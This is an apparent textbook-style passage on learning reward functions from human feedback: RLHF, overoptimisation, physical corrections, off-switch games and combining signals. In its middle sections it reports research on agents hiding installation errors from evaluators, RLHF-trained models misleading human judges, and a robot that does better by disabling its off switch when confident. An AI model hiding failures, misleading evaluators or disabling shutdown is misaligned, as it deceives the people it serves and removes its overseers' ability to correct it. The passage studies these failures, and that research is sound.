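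Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent acted and trained on the reward model's current scores. The second cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and sent pairs of them to a person, who could prefer one, call them equal, or say that they were impossible to compare. The third refitted the reward model to all the labels so far. The team assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but people still make mistakes on easy pairs.

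Most of the labels came from contractors, who read one or two sentences describing the task and took three to five seconds per pair. The agent never saw the true score of the game or task, which the researchers used only to measure the results. With 700 human labels per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 labels per game, it learned substantially on most of the seven Atari games but failed to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human-feedback result came from a single run, so small differences between tasks don't mean much.

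An agent also learned from comparisons to do a task for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

In two cases the human labels worked better than the benchmark's score. Contractors who watched a driving game tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which the game's score did not, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the score. The instructions for a four-legged robot asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn. The labels carried information that the benchmark scores lacked. They were also evidence of what contractors took the instructions to mean, which is not quite the same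 as what the contractors, or the researchers, valued.

The basic method is still in use. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes RLHF with the same formula and the same loop of sampling comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy. The main variation for language models is to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using methods such as direct preference optimisation.

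### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

A contractor who watches two seconds of video sees roughly what the robot did. A user whose assistant has searched the web or run commands on a server sees only the final answer or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. They keep the Boltzmann model but assume that people compare what they believe happened:

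P(log A preferred to log B) = σ(β · (E[G | A] − E[G | B])).

Here G is the true reward of the whole trajectory, and E[G | A] is its average over everything the person thinks might have happened, given log A. A standard reward model doesn't account for these beliefs, so it learns how good each trajectory looks to the person, and training on it teaches the policy to produce trajectories that look good.

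Their simplest example is an agent that installs software. It has already installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 to the user, and could now install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. A successful installation is worth another 10 and a failed one −5. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages. If the installation succeeds, the usual success message appears in the log. If it fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. The user dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

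Suppose the installation works half the time. Installing with normal logging is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 3. But if the evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a log that doesn't mention CUDA conceals a failure, that log looks worth 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, while a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, more than the 3.5 for normal logging, so RLHF selects it.

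| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and scores higher for it. Hiding errors beats honest logging whenever the evaluator's suspicion that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80 percent sure of a concealed failure will therefore reward the agent for a silent log, because it still looks better than a certain failure.

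A more suspicious evaluator causes a different problem, shown in the two right-hand columns. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which an evaluator with 90 percent suspicion takes for a concealed failure. The agent scores best if it attempts the installation, which will probably fail, and logs the failure to show that it hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

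They prove that when the log depends in a fixed way on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, as long as the truly best policy doesn't look equally good. The proof doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't prevent these failures, since the result already assumes an unlimited supply.

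The theorem assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. An ideal evaluator who knew which policy produced the logs would be right on average and give correct feedback. Real evaluators are somewhere between these two cases. They would presumably grow more suspicious after discovering a few hidden failures, but as the table shows, this can lead the agent to switch from hiding failures to showing off.

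A natural fix is to build the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none. In the fourth simulation, the comparisons didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the labels determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit every label perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with hidden errors, as long as it undervalues success without them enough to keep the average the same. In real use, somebody would also have to find out what each evaluator believes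 about each log, which seems much harder than collecting the labels.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers after training

Lang and colleagues use constructed examples to show what training can reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead real people. The evaluators in that study could in principle see everything but had little time.

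One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for the choice. Another was to write a program for an algorithmic problem. The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes per problem and could run the code on their own test cases.

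They used three training rewards, only one of which came from pairwise comparisons of the kind described here. It was a reward model fitted to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The second was a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments in the question-answering task itself. The third was for programming, where there weren't enough human labels to fit a reward model, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated what evaluators had done in a pilot study, and its correlation with their verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

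| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct | Upper limit on the likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Questions, judgements on the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

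People approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct, so approval became weaker evidence of correctness. The last column shows how strong that evidence could be. The likelihood ratio of an approval is the share of correct outputs that people approve divided by the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The first share can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the second share. With the Chatbot Arena reward, an approval could multiply the odds that an answer was correct by at most 2.1 before training and 1.4 afterwards, if the rates in the table hold for wrong answers in general.

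Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, it improved at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

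The evaluators' comments suggest how the models did it. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's checks.

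These results come from 2024 and cover small models on two tasks, so the numbers shouldn't be read as estimates for current assistants. The evaluators also had time limits, and would presumably have caught more of the errors with a whole day per answer, though professional data labelers don't usually have that long.

### When the policy outgrows its labels

Even perfectly accurate labels become less useful if the policy changes enough. People label pairs of outputs from some version of the policy, and the reward model has to extrapolate to other outputs. Training then searches for outputs with high scores, including some that the reward model scores too highly.

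Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this overoptimisation happens. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward and labelled every pair of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

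They measured the policy's movement by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, which is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward gained followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how fast that rate declines. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, after which the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from. In the second, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.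 The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Simple noise doesn't explain the decline. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher scores would still raise the true reward, but by less than the score, because high scores would partly reflect noise. If the true reward and the noise had equal variances, for example, the true reward would rise by half a point on average for each extra point of score. Since it fell instead, the reward model's errors must have been worse than this among the outputs that optimisation found.

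Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved results, but training on the same labels four times did not. Developers commonly penalize divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. This penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't raise the highest true reward the policy could reach at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

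Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons. The study used another language model's verdicts in place of the true reward.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the constants. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat training as a selection problem, in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s and the policy uses M comparisons to choose a good one. If K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain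 is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N random draws exceeds the average by only about s · √(2 · log N). Once K passes the logarithm, letting the policy move further can't raise this limit and in practice risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

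Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with up to 300,000 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion as proxies. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. They also cite work in which combining several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, reduced overoptimisation. By 2026, researchers could describe the problem more precisely and reduce it, but they had not eliminated it.

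The most direct reply is to gather fresh labels as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 and also tested what happens without it. When all the labels came from the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues doesn't rule out larger gains from fresh labels, because it assumes that the pairs were chosen without any knowledge of their rewards. Pairs from an improved policy are already a selection of better answers, and labeling them corrects the reward model where correction is most needed.

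Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes about what the evaluator prefers, but they don't correct the evaluator's mistakes about what happened. The scaling experiments excluded this second kind of mistake because their labels came from the same model that defined the true reward. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with 50 percent suspicion will prefer the silent log to the visible failure in every new batch of logs, and each new label will strengthen the reward model's prediction that the user wants errors hidden.

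## Corrections and shutdown commands

In a comparison, the agent produces both options and the person only chooses between them. A person who takes hold of a robot arm during a task can show it a path it never proposed, and a person with an off switch can stop it.

Engineers have traditionally treated a push on a robot as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach for robots that work next to people, the arm gives way like a spring when somebody pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold the arm down the whole way. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the push is also information about how the robot should do the task.

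### From a push to new reward weights

The person could have pushed in any direction and with any force, so the choice set consists of all the displacements they could have caused. The force acts at one moment, but the person presumably wants more than a brief dip in the path. The robot therefore spreads the push along its planned path ξ_R to estimate the path ξ_H that the person would have preferred:

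ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U.

Here U contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all other moments, μ sets the scale, and the matrix A determines how neighbouring points move together. Suppose the plan has seven points, the two ends stay fixed, and a push lowers the mug by 6 cm at the middle point. With the version of A used in a follow-up paper, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the points on either side drop by 4 cm and the next ones by 2 cm.

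The robot then treats ξ_H as a Boltzmann choice. With w for the reward weights and φ(ξ) for the feature totals along a path, as before,

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w·φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

The second term is a penalty for effort, because people rarely drag a robot arm a long way for a small improvement. An exact calculation would have to consider every path the person might have wanted, which takes too long when somebody's hand is already on the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the calculation around the current path and give the weights a bell-shaped prior with variance α. The most probable weights are then

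w_new = w_old + α · [φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)].

Each weight moves in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. In the example, the mug's height summed over the path falls by 18 cm, so with α = 0.01 the weight on height falls by 0.18. The robot plans again with the new weights and keeps the mug low after the person has let go. It can also generalise within the task, so a push away from one obstacle makes it stay farther from the next one.

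Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. It tilted the cup in one, carried it too high in another and passed over a laptop in the third. Participants did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the ordinary one. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said that if they pushed hard enough, it sometimes seemed to fall into another mode.

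Bajcsy and colleagues had no access to participants' private preferences, so they chose the desired path and showed it to participants beforehand. The study is good evidence that pushes can convey an objective to a robot, but it doesn't test whether they convey what people want in their own kitchens. The robot also knew in advance which two features mattered in each task.

### Features that the person changed by accident

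The update rule treats every change as intentional. Suppose the person who pushed the mug down also pulled it 2 cm towards themselves without meaning to. The pull is spread along the path, so it reduces the mug's total distance from the person by 6 cm, and the weight on distance falls by 0.06. The robot infers that the person wants the mug lower and, a third as strongly, closer to their body.

Losey and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the robot updates only the feature that changed most. In the example, it would learn about height and ignore distance. They simulated a person who wanted a cup carried lower but tended to pull it towards their body. This person had to correct the original robot at 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned, compared with 3.56 for the modified robot.

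Results with twelve real participants were less clear. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the modified robot learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the height less accurately. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but participants didn't spend significantly less time or force correcting it. The modification assumes that people correct one thing at a time and that the largest change is the intended one. If a gentle downward push tips the cup sharply, the robot will learn about the tilt instead of the height.

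### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

Some ambiguities remain even if the person pushes the robot's arm perfectly. If a cup stands next to a laptop, pushing the arm away from one also moves it away from the other, so the correction doesn't show which object the person is worried about. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose letting the person move the objects instead, in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. The edit can't be about the robot's speed or posture, because neither has changed.

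Suppose the person values getting the right object out of the way at 2 and moving the wrong one at 0. At β = 1, moving the laptop and leaving the cup gives a likelihood ratio of 7.39 in favour of the laptop being the problem. Dragging the arm away from both gives a ratio of 1.

In an earlier method, a person guides the robot from a bad situation to a good one, and a neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along the way. Ngui and colleagues extended this method to include sequences in which the objects move. They compared the earlier method with three network designs of their own in three simulated scenarios, with five random seeds for each amount of data.

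| Scenario | Learning from robot motion | Learning from scene edits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All the networks learned it | One design learned it consistently; two marked too wide an area; the earlier method mostly failed |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No network singled out the laptop | One design came close to the true feature; two marked too wide an area; the earlier method failed |
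| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | Two designs made almost no error with a closed cup | Not tested |

The second scenario is the important one because more corrections of the robot's motion would not have helped there. The design that succeeded used hand-built descriptions of each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Ngui and colleagues generated all the examples themselves and left a user study for later, so we don't know whether people would choose to make such edits or make them cleanly. Someone might move a laptop to use it, for example. An edit also identifies the object but not which of its properties matter, so a robot that learns to avoid the laptop can't tell whether it should avoid a tablet too.

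### Pressing the switch as a comparison

A shutdown command looks like a much poorer signal than a push, since it contains no alternative path. Jeon and colleagues point out that the alternative is implicit. The person could have done nothing, in which case the robot would have completed its plan. By pressing the switch, they chose a trajectory in which the robot follows the plan up to that moment and then stays where it is. Under the Boltzmann model,

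P(press) = σ(β · [r(stop here) − r(carry on)]),

which is the formula for a comparison between two trajectories.

Suppose the arm is about to carry a cup over a laptop, and stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is worth −3 if the person minds and +1 if they don't. At β = 1, they press the switch with probability 0.95 if they mind and 0.27 if they don't, so a press is 3.5 times as likely from someone who minds. The robot can infer from a press that stopping was better than this plan, but not whether a path around the laptop would have been better still.

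### The off-switch game

All this assumes that the robot lets the person press the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot that wants to do what is best for a person would do so. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch, which is worth E[U] on average;
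- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or press the switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A person who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then lets the robot keep the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones, so Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. But if the person presses the switch at random, the press contains no information about U, and waiting is never better than the best other option.

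Suppose that the action is worth either +4 or −4, and that the person makes the wrong decision a fixed share of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time | Wait, person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

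If the robot is 75 percent sure that its action is good, it should wait for a person who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time. If the person makes mistakes 40 percent of the time, as the Boltzmann model predicts here at β = 0.1, waiting has an expected value of 1.4 and acting has an expected value of 2, so the robot does better by disabling the off switch. When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, waiting is better only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by going ahead.

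Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v:

Δ = v · E[π′(U)] − |m| · P(overruled).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the person's permission depends on U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random. In the paper's example of the second term being larger, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

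A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Following orders or inferring preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question to a series of orders. At each step, a person tells the robot which action to take, sometimes wrongly, and the robot decides whether to comply. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well, on average, by acting on the preferences it infers from all the orders so far as by obeying every order. The two policies are equally good only if the person never errs.

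The earlier example of short and long answers shows why. At β = 1 and a difference of 2, a user who likes short answers asks for one 88 percent of the time and mistakenly asks for a long one otherwise, so an obedient assistant gives the right length 88 percent of the time. An assistant that starts with even odds and receives nine requests for short answers and one for a long answer will conclude that the user likes short answers, with odds of about nine million to one. It will then answer briefly every time, even when asked for a long answer, and will almost always be right.

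But the user may have wanted a long answer that one time because the question was about medication. If the assistant's model has no feature for the topic, the assistant will overrule a sensible order with great confidence. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had superfluous features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

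If a robot uses the weights that make the orders most probable, without a prior, a wrong β only rescales those weights and doesn't change its choices. This robot also follows a person's first order unless no possible weights could make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues used this fact to test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

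### Deference that ends with uncertainty

In the off-switch game, the robot defers only because it doesn't know what the person wants, and every order or button press reduces that uncertainty. In the last row of the table, the robot is certain, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any chance of human error then makes waiting worse than acting. *The Off-Switch Game* is often cited as an argument for uncertain machines, and it is equally an argument that a confident machine will not accept correction from fallible people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the person's preferences from their signals. If the person is only partly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

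This is acceptable if the robot's confidence is justified, because the person would also want it to ignore their mistakes. But the confidence comes from the robot's model of the person, which may be the thing that needs correcting. In the lava example, one false belief about what Alice had seen made the robot more than 99.9 percent sure that lava was harmless. With equal stakes, it would no longer wait for a person who made one mistake in a thousand.

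A robot has somewhat more reason to defer when an action could do much more harm than good. If the robot is 99 percent sure that an action is worth +4 but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is worth −100, acting at once has an expected value of 2.96, while waiting for a person who errs 10 percent of the time has an expected value of 3.46. A robot can therefore be quite confident and still defer if it takes the possibility of disaster seriously, but not if its model excludes that possibility.

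Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their game, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information it needs from them, and then decide for itself. They also describe an earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues, in 2015, to modify an agent's utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave the same. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

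### When nobody intervenes

A robot usually finishes its task without anyone touching it. When that happens, the update rule for pushes leaves the weights unchanged, because the corrected path is the same as the planned one. In Jeon and colleagues' model of the off switch, however, doing nothing is one of the person's two options, so it is also evidence about the person's values.

Leaving the switch alone can even be stronger evidence than pressing it. In the laptop example, a person who minds leaves it alone with probability 0.05, and one who doesn't mind with probability 0.73. Not pressing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 15.4 in favour of the person not minding, while a press has a ratio of 3.5 in favour of their minding. But these figures assume that the person is watching. Someone who has left the room won't press the switch, whatever they would have thought of the plan.

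| Chance that the person is watching | Ratio of a press (they mind) | Ratio of silence (they don't mind) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The middle column is constant because only a person who is there can press the switch. Silence can also occur when nobody is there, and even a 10 percent chance that nobody was watching cuts its ratio by about two thirds. The error from assuming that someone is always watching compounds over repeated runs. If there is an independent 10 percent chance that someone is watching each run, ten silent runs justify odds of about 2 to 1 that the person doesn't mind, but a robot that assumes constant supervision will put the odds at several hundred billion to one.

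The effort of intervening also matters. If reaching the switch reduces the person's reward by 1 unit, the ratio for silence falls from 15.4 to 7.4, because some people who mind decide it isn't worth getting up. The ratio for a press rises from 3.5 to 7.4, because people who don't mind become much less likely to press the switch by mistake. In Losey and colleagues' simulations, the person stepped in only when the robot's error passed a threshold, so silence meant only that the path was tolerable, not necessarily that it was the one they wanted.

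Silence is evidence only if the person could also have intervened in time. If the robot moves too fast for the person to react, or has disabled the switch, silence is certain under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 even if the person is watching closely.

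## Combining several kinds of feedback

A person might show a household robot how to load the dishwasher, push its arm away from a glass, and later switch it off. To learn from all three, the robot needs a way to determine how much weight to give a push relative to a demonstration. It also needs a way to determine whether the signals are separate pieces of evidence or repeated expressions of the same opinion.

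### One formula for every signal

Jeon and colleagues call their reading of feedback as Boltzmann choices reward-rational choice. Besides a choice set C, it requires a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a sentence or a button press isn't a trajectory. The Boltzmann model then gives

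P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ξ) | ψ(c)]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ξ) | ψ(c′)]),

where E[r(ξ) | ψ(c)] is the average true reward of the trajectories that option c stands for.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of the trajectories that obey it |
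| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected |

Written reward functions, corrections and the off switch fit the same formula, with the groundings described in the sections about them.

The instruction row shows how the choice set, meaning everything the person could have said, affects what a robot can infer. A robot can obey "stay out of the water" by walking round a pond or by never moving. Suppose one person wants the robot to reach the other side and values walking round at 2 and standing still at 0, while another wants it to stay still and has the opposite values. Averaged over the two ways of obeying, the instruction is worth 1 to each person. If it were the only thing they could say, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it wouldn't help the robot tell them apart. But they could also have said "don't move", which is worth 0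 to the first person and 2 to the second. At β = 1, the first person says "stay out of the water" with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, so the instruction is 2.7 times as likely to come from the person who wants the robot to reach the other side. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula coincides with a standard model of it.

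Praise works like a comparison between the robot's performance and its owner's expectations, which the robot may never see. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how its performance compared with their expectations. If a robot's performance is worth 3 and its owner expected 1, the owner praises it with probability 0.88 at β = 1. If the owner later comes to expect 5, the same performance earns praise with probability 0.12. A robot that treated praise and punishment as fixed scores of +1 and −1 would wrongly conclude that its owner's tastes had changed.

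In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, the comparison gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because they could have demonstrated a path that stopped short. A correction rules out about as much as the demonstration but gives no evidence about the goal, since every corrected path still ends at the goal.

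A small version of the example shows why a demonstration can give more evidence than a comparison. Suppose crossing the rug has a reward of either −2 or 0 for the person, reaching the goal has a reward of either 2 or 0, and there are four paths, one for each combination of crossing or avoiding the rug and reaching or missing the goal. If the person compares the two paths that reach the goal, then at β = 1 they are 1.76 times as likely to choose the one around the rug if they mind the rug as if they don't, and equally likely to choose it whether or not they value the goal. If they instead demonstrate that path, they are choosing it from all four, which is 1.76 times as likely if they mind the rug and also 1.76 times as likely if they value the goal.

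Because every signal has a likelihood given the same reward function, the robot can combine them. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that trades off efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate reward functions. A written reward that works in two training scenes leaves many candidates that produce wrong paths in two new scenes. An improved path and then a single comparison remove those candidates, and all that remain produce the right path in all four scenes. Jeon and colleagues constructed the example to make the point, so it doesn't show how much feedback real users would need to give.

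### How much each stream counts

If several signals are independent given the true reward, their likelihoods multiply, as with Ratner and colleagues' separate proxies. In the model, how much each signal counts depends only on its own rationality coefficient β and choice set C.

The number of options limits how much evidence a single choice can give that a person has a preference. An indifferent person picks each of N options with probability 1/N, and a person with a preference picks an option with probability at most 1. Any pick is therefore at most N times as likely under a preference as under indifference. A comparison between two options can at most double the odds that the person has a preference, while a demonstration chosen from a thousand possible paths could multiply those odds by up to a thousand.

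How close the evidence comes to this ceiling depends on β. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing more, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. With two options that differ by 2, someone with β = 1 loses 0.24 per choice on average, and someone with β = 0.1 loses 0.90.

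A person's β may differ from one kind of feedback to another. Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, and steering a robot arm with seven joints is harder still. Suppose a user picks a short answer over a long one, with β = 1 and a difference of 2 as before. They then dictate three sample answers, all of which come out long because they dictate with β = 0.1. The correct odds are about 4 to 1 that the user prefers short answers. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both kinds of feedback would calculate odds of 55 to 1 that the user prefers long ones.

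One way to estimate β is to give people a task with a known right answer, for instance by telling them what to aim for. If they choose correctly 73 percent of the time when the better option is worth 2 more, β is about 0.5. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) argue for fitting β to data separately for each kind of feedback. In simulations and a user study, they found that this improved the learned reward, and that overestimating β could make it much worse. This fits the dictation example, where the mistake was to trust the unreliable stream too much. Underestimating β mostly slows learning, because the agent needs more feedback to reach the same conclusion. However, an estimate from a calibration task may not apply at home if people take more care during the task.

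### Counting the same judgement twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the signals are independent given the true reward. Suppose three people independently label an answer, and each label is three times as likely if the user prefers short answers. From even odds, the three labels give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. Now suppose instead that one user gives a long answer a thumbs-down, picks a shorter one, and then cuts the long one by half, all because of a single first impression. These three signals reflect one judgement, so the odds should be 3 to 1. An agent that multiplies them would be 96 percent sure that the user prefers short answers, when it should be 75 percent sure.

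A system can also create the copies itself when it converts one kind of feedback into another. Suppose that a demonstration is worth 2 more to the person than each of 100 things the agent has done. A developer could record this as 100 comparisons that the demonstration won. At β = 1, each result is 1.76 times as likely as it would be if the person were indifferent, and multiplying the 100 ratios gives about 4 × 10²⁴. If the developer instead records the demonstration as one choice from 101 options, the ratio is about 7.

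Brown and colleagues use the second kind of encoding in LEOPARD, their method for learning from preferences and demonstrations. They represent feedback as partial orderings, in which some trajectories rank above others and the rest stay unranked. Each trajectory in an ordering counts as a choice from a set that contains it and everything ranked below it:

P = exp(β · r(τ)) / [exp(β · r(τ)) + Σ exp(β · r(τ′))],

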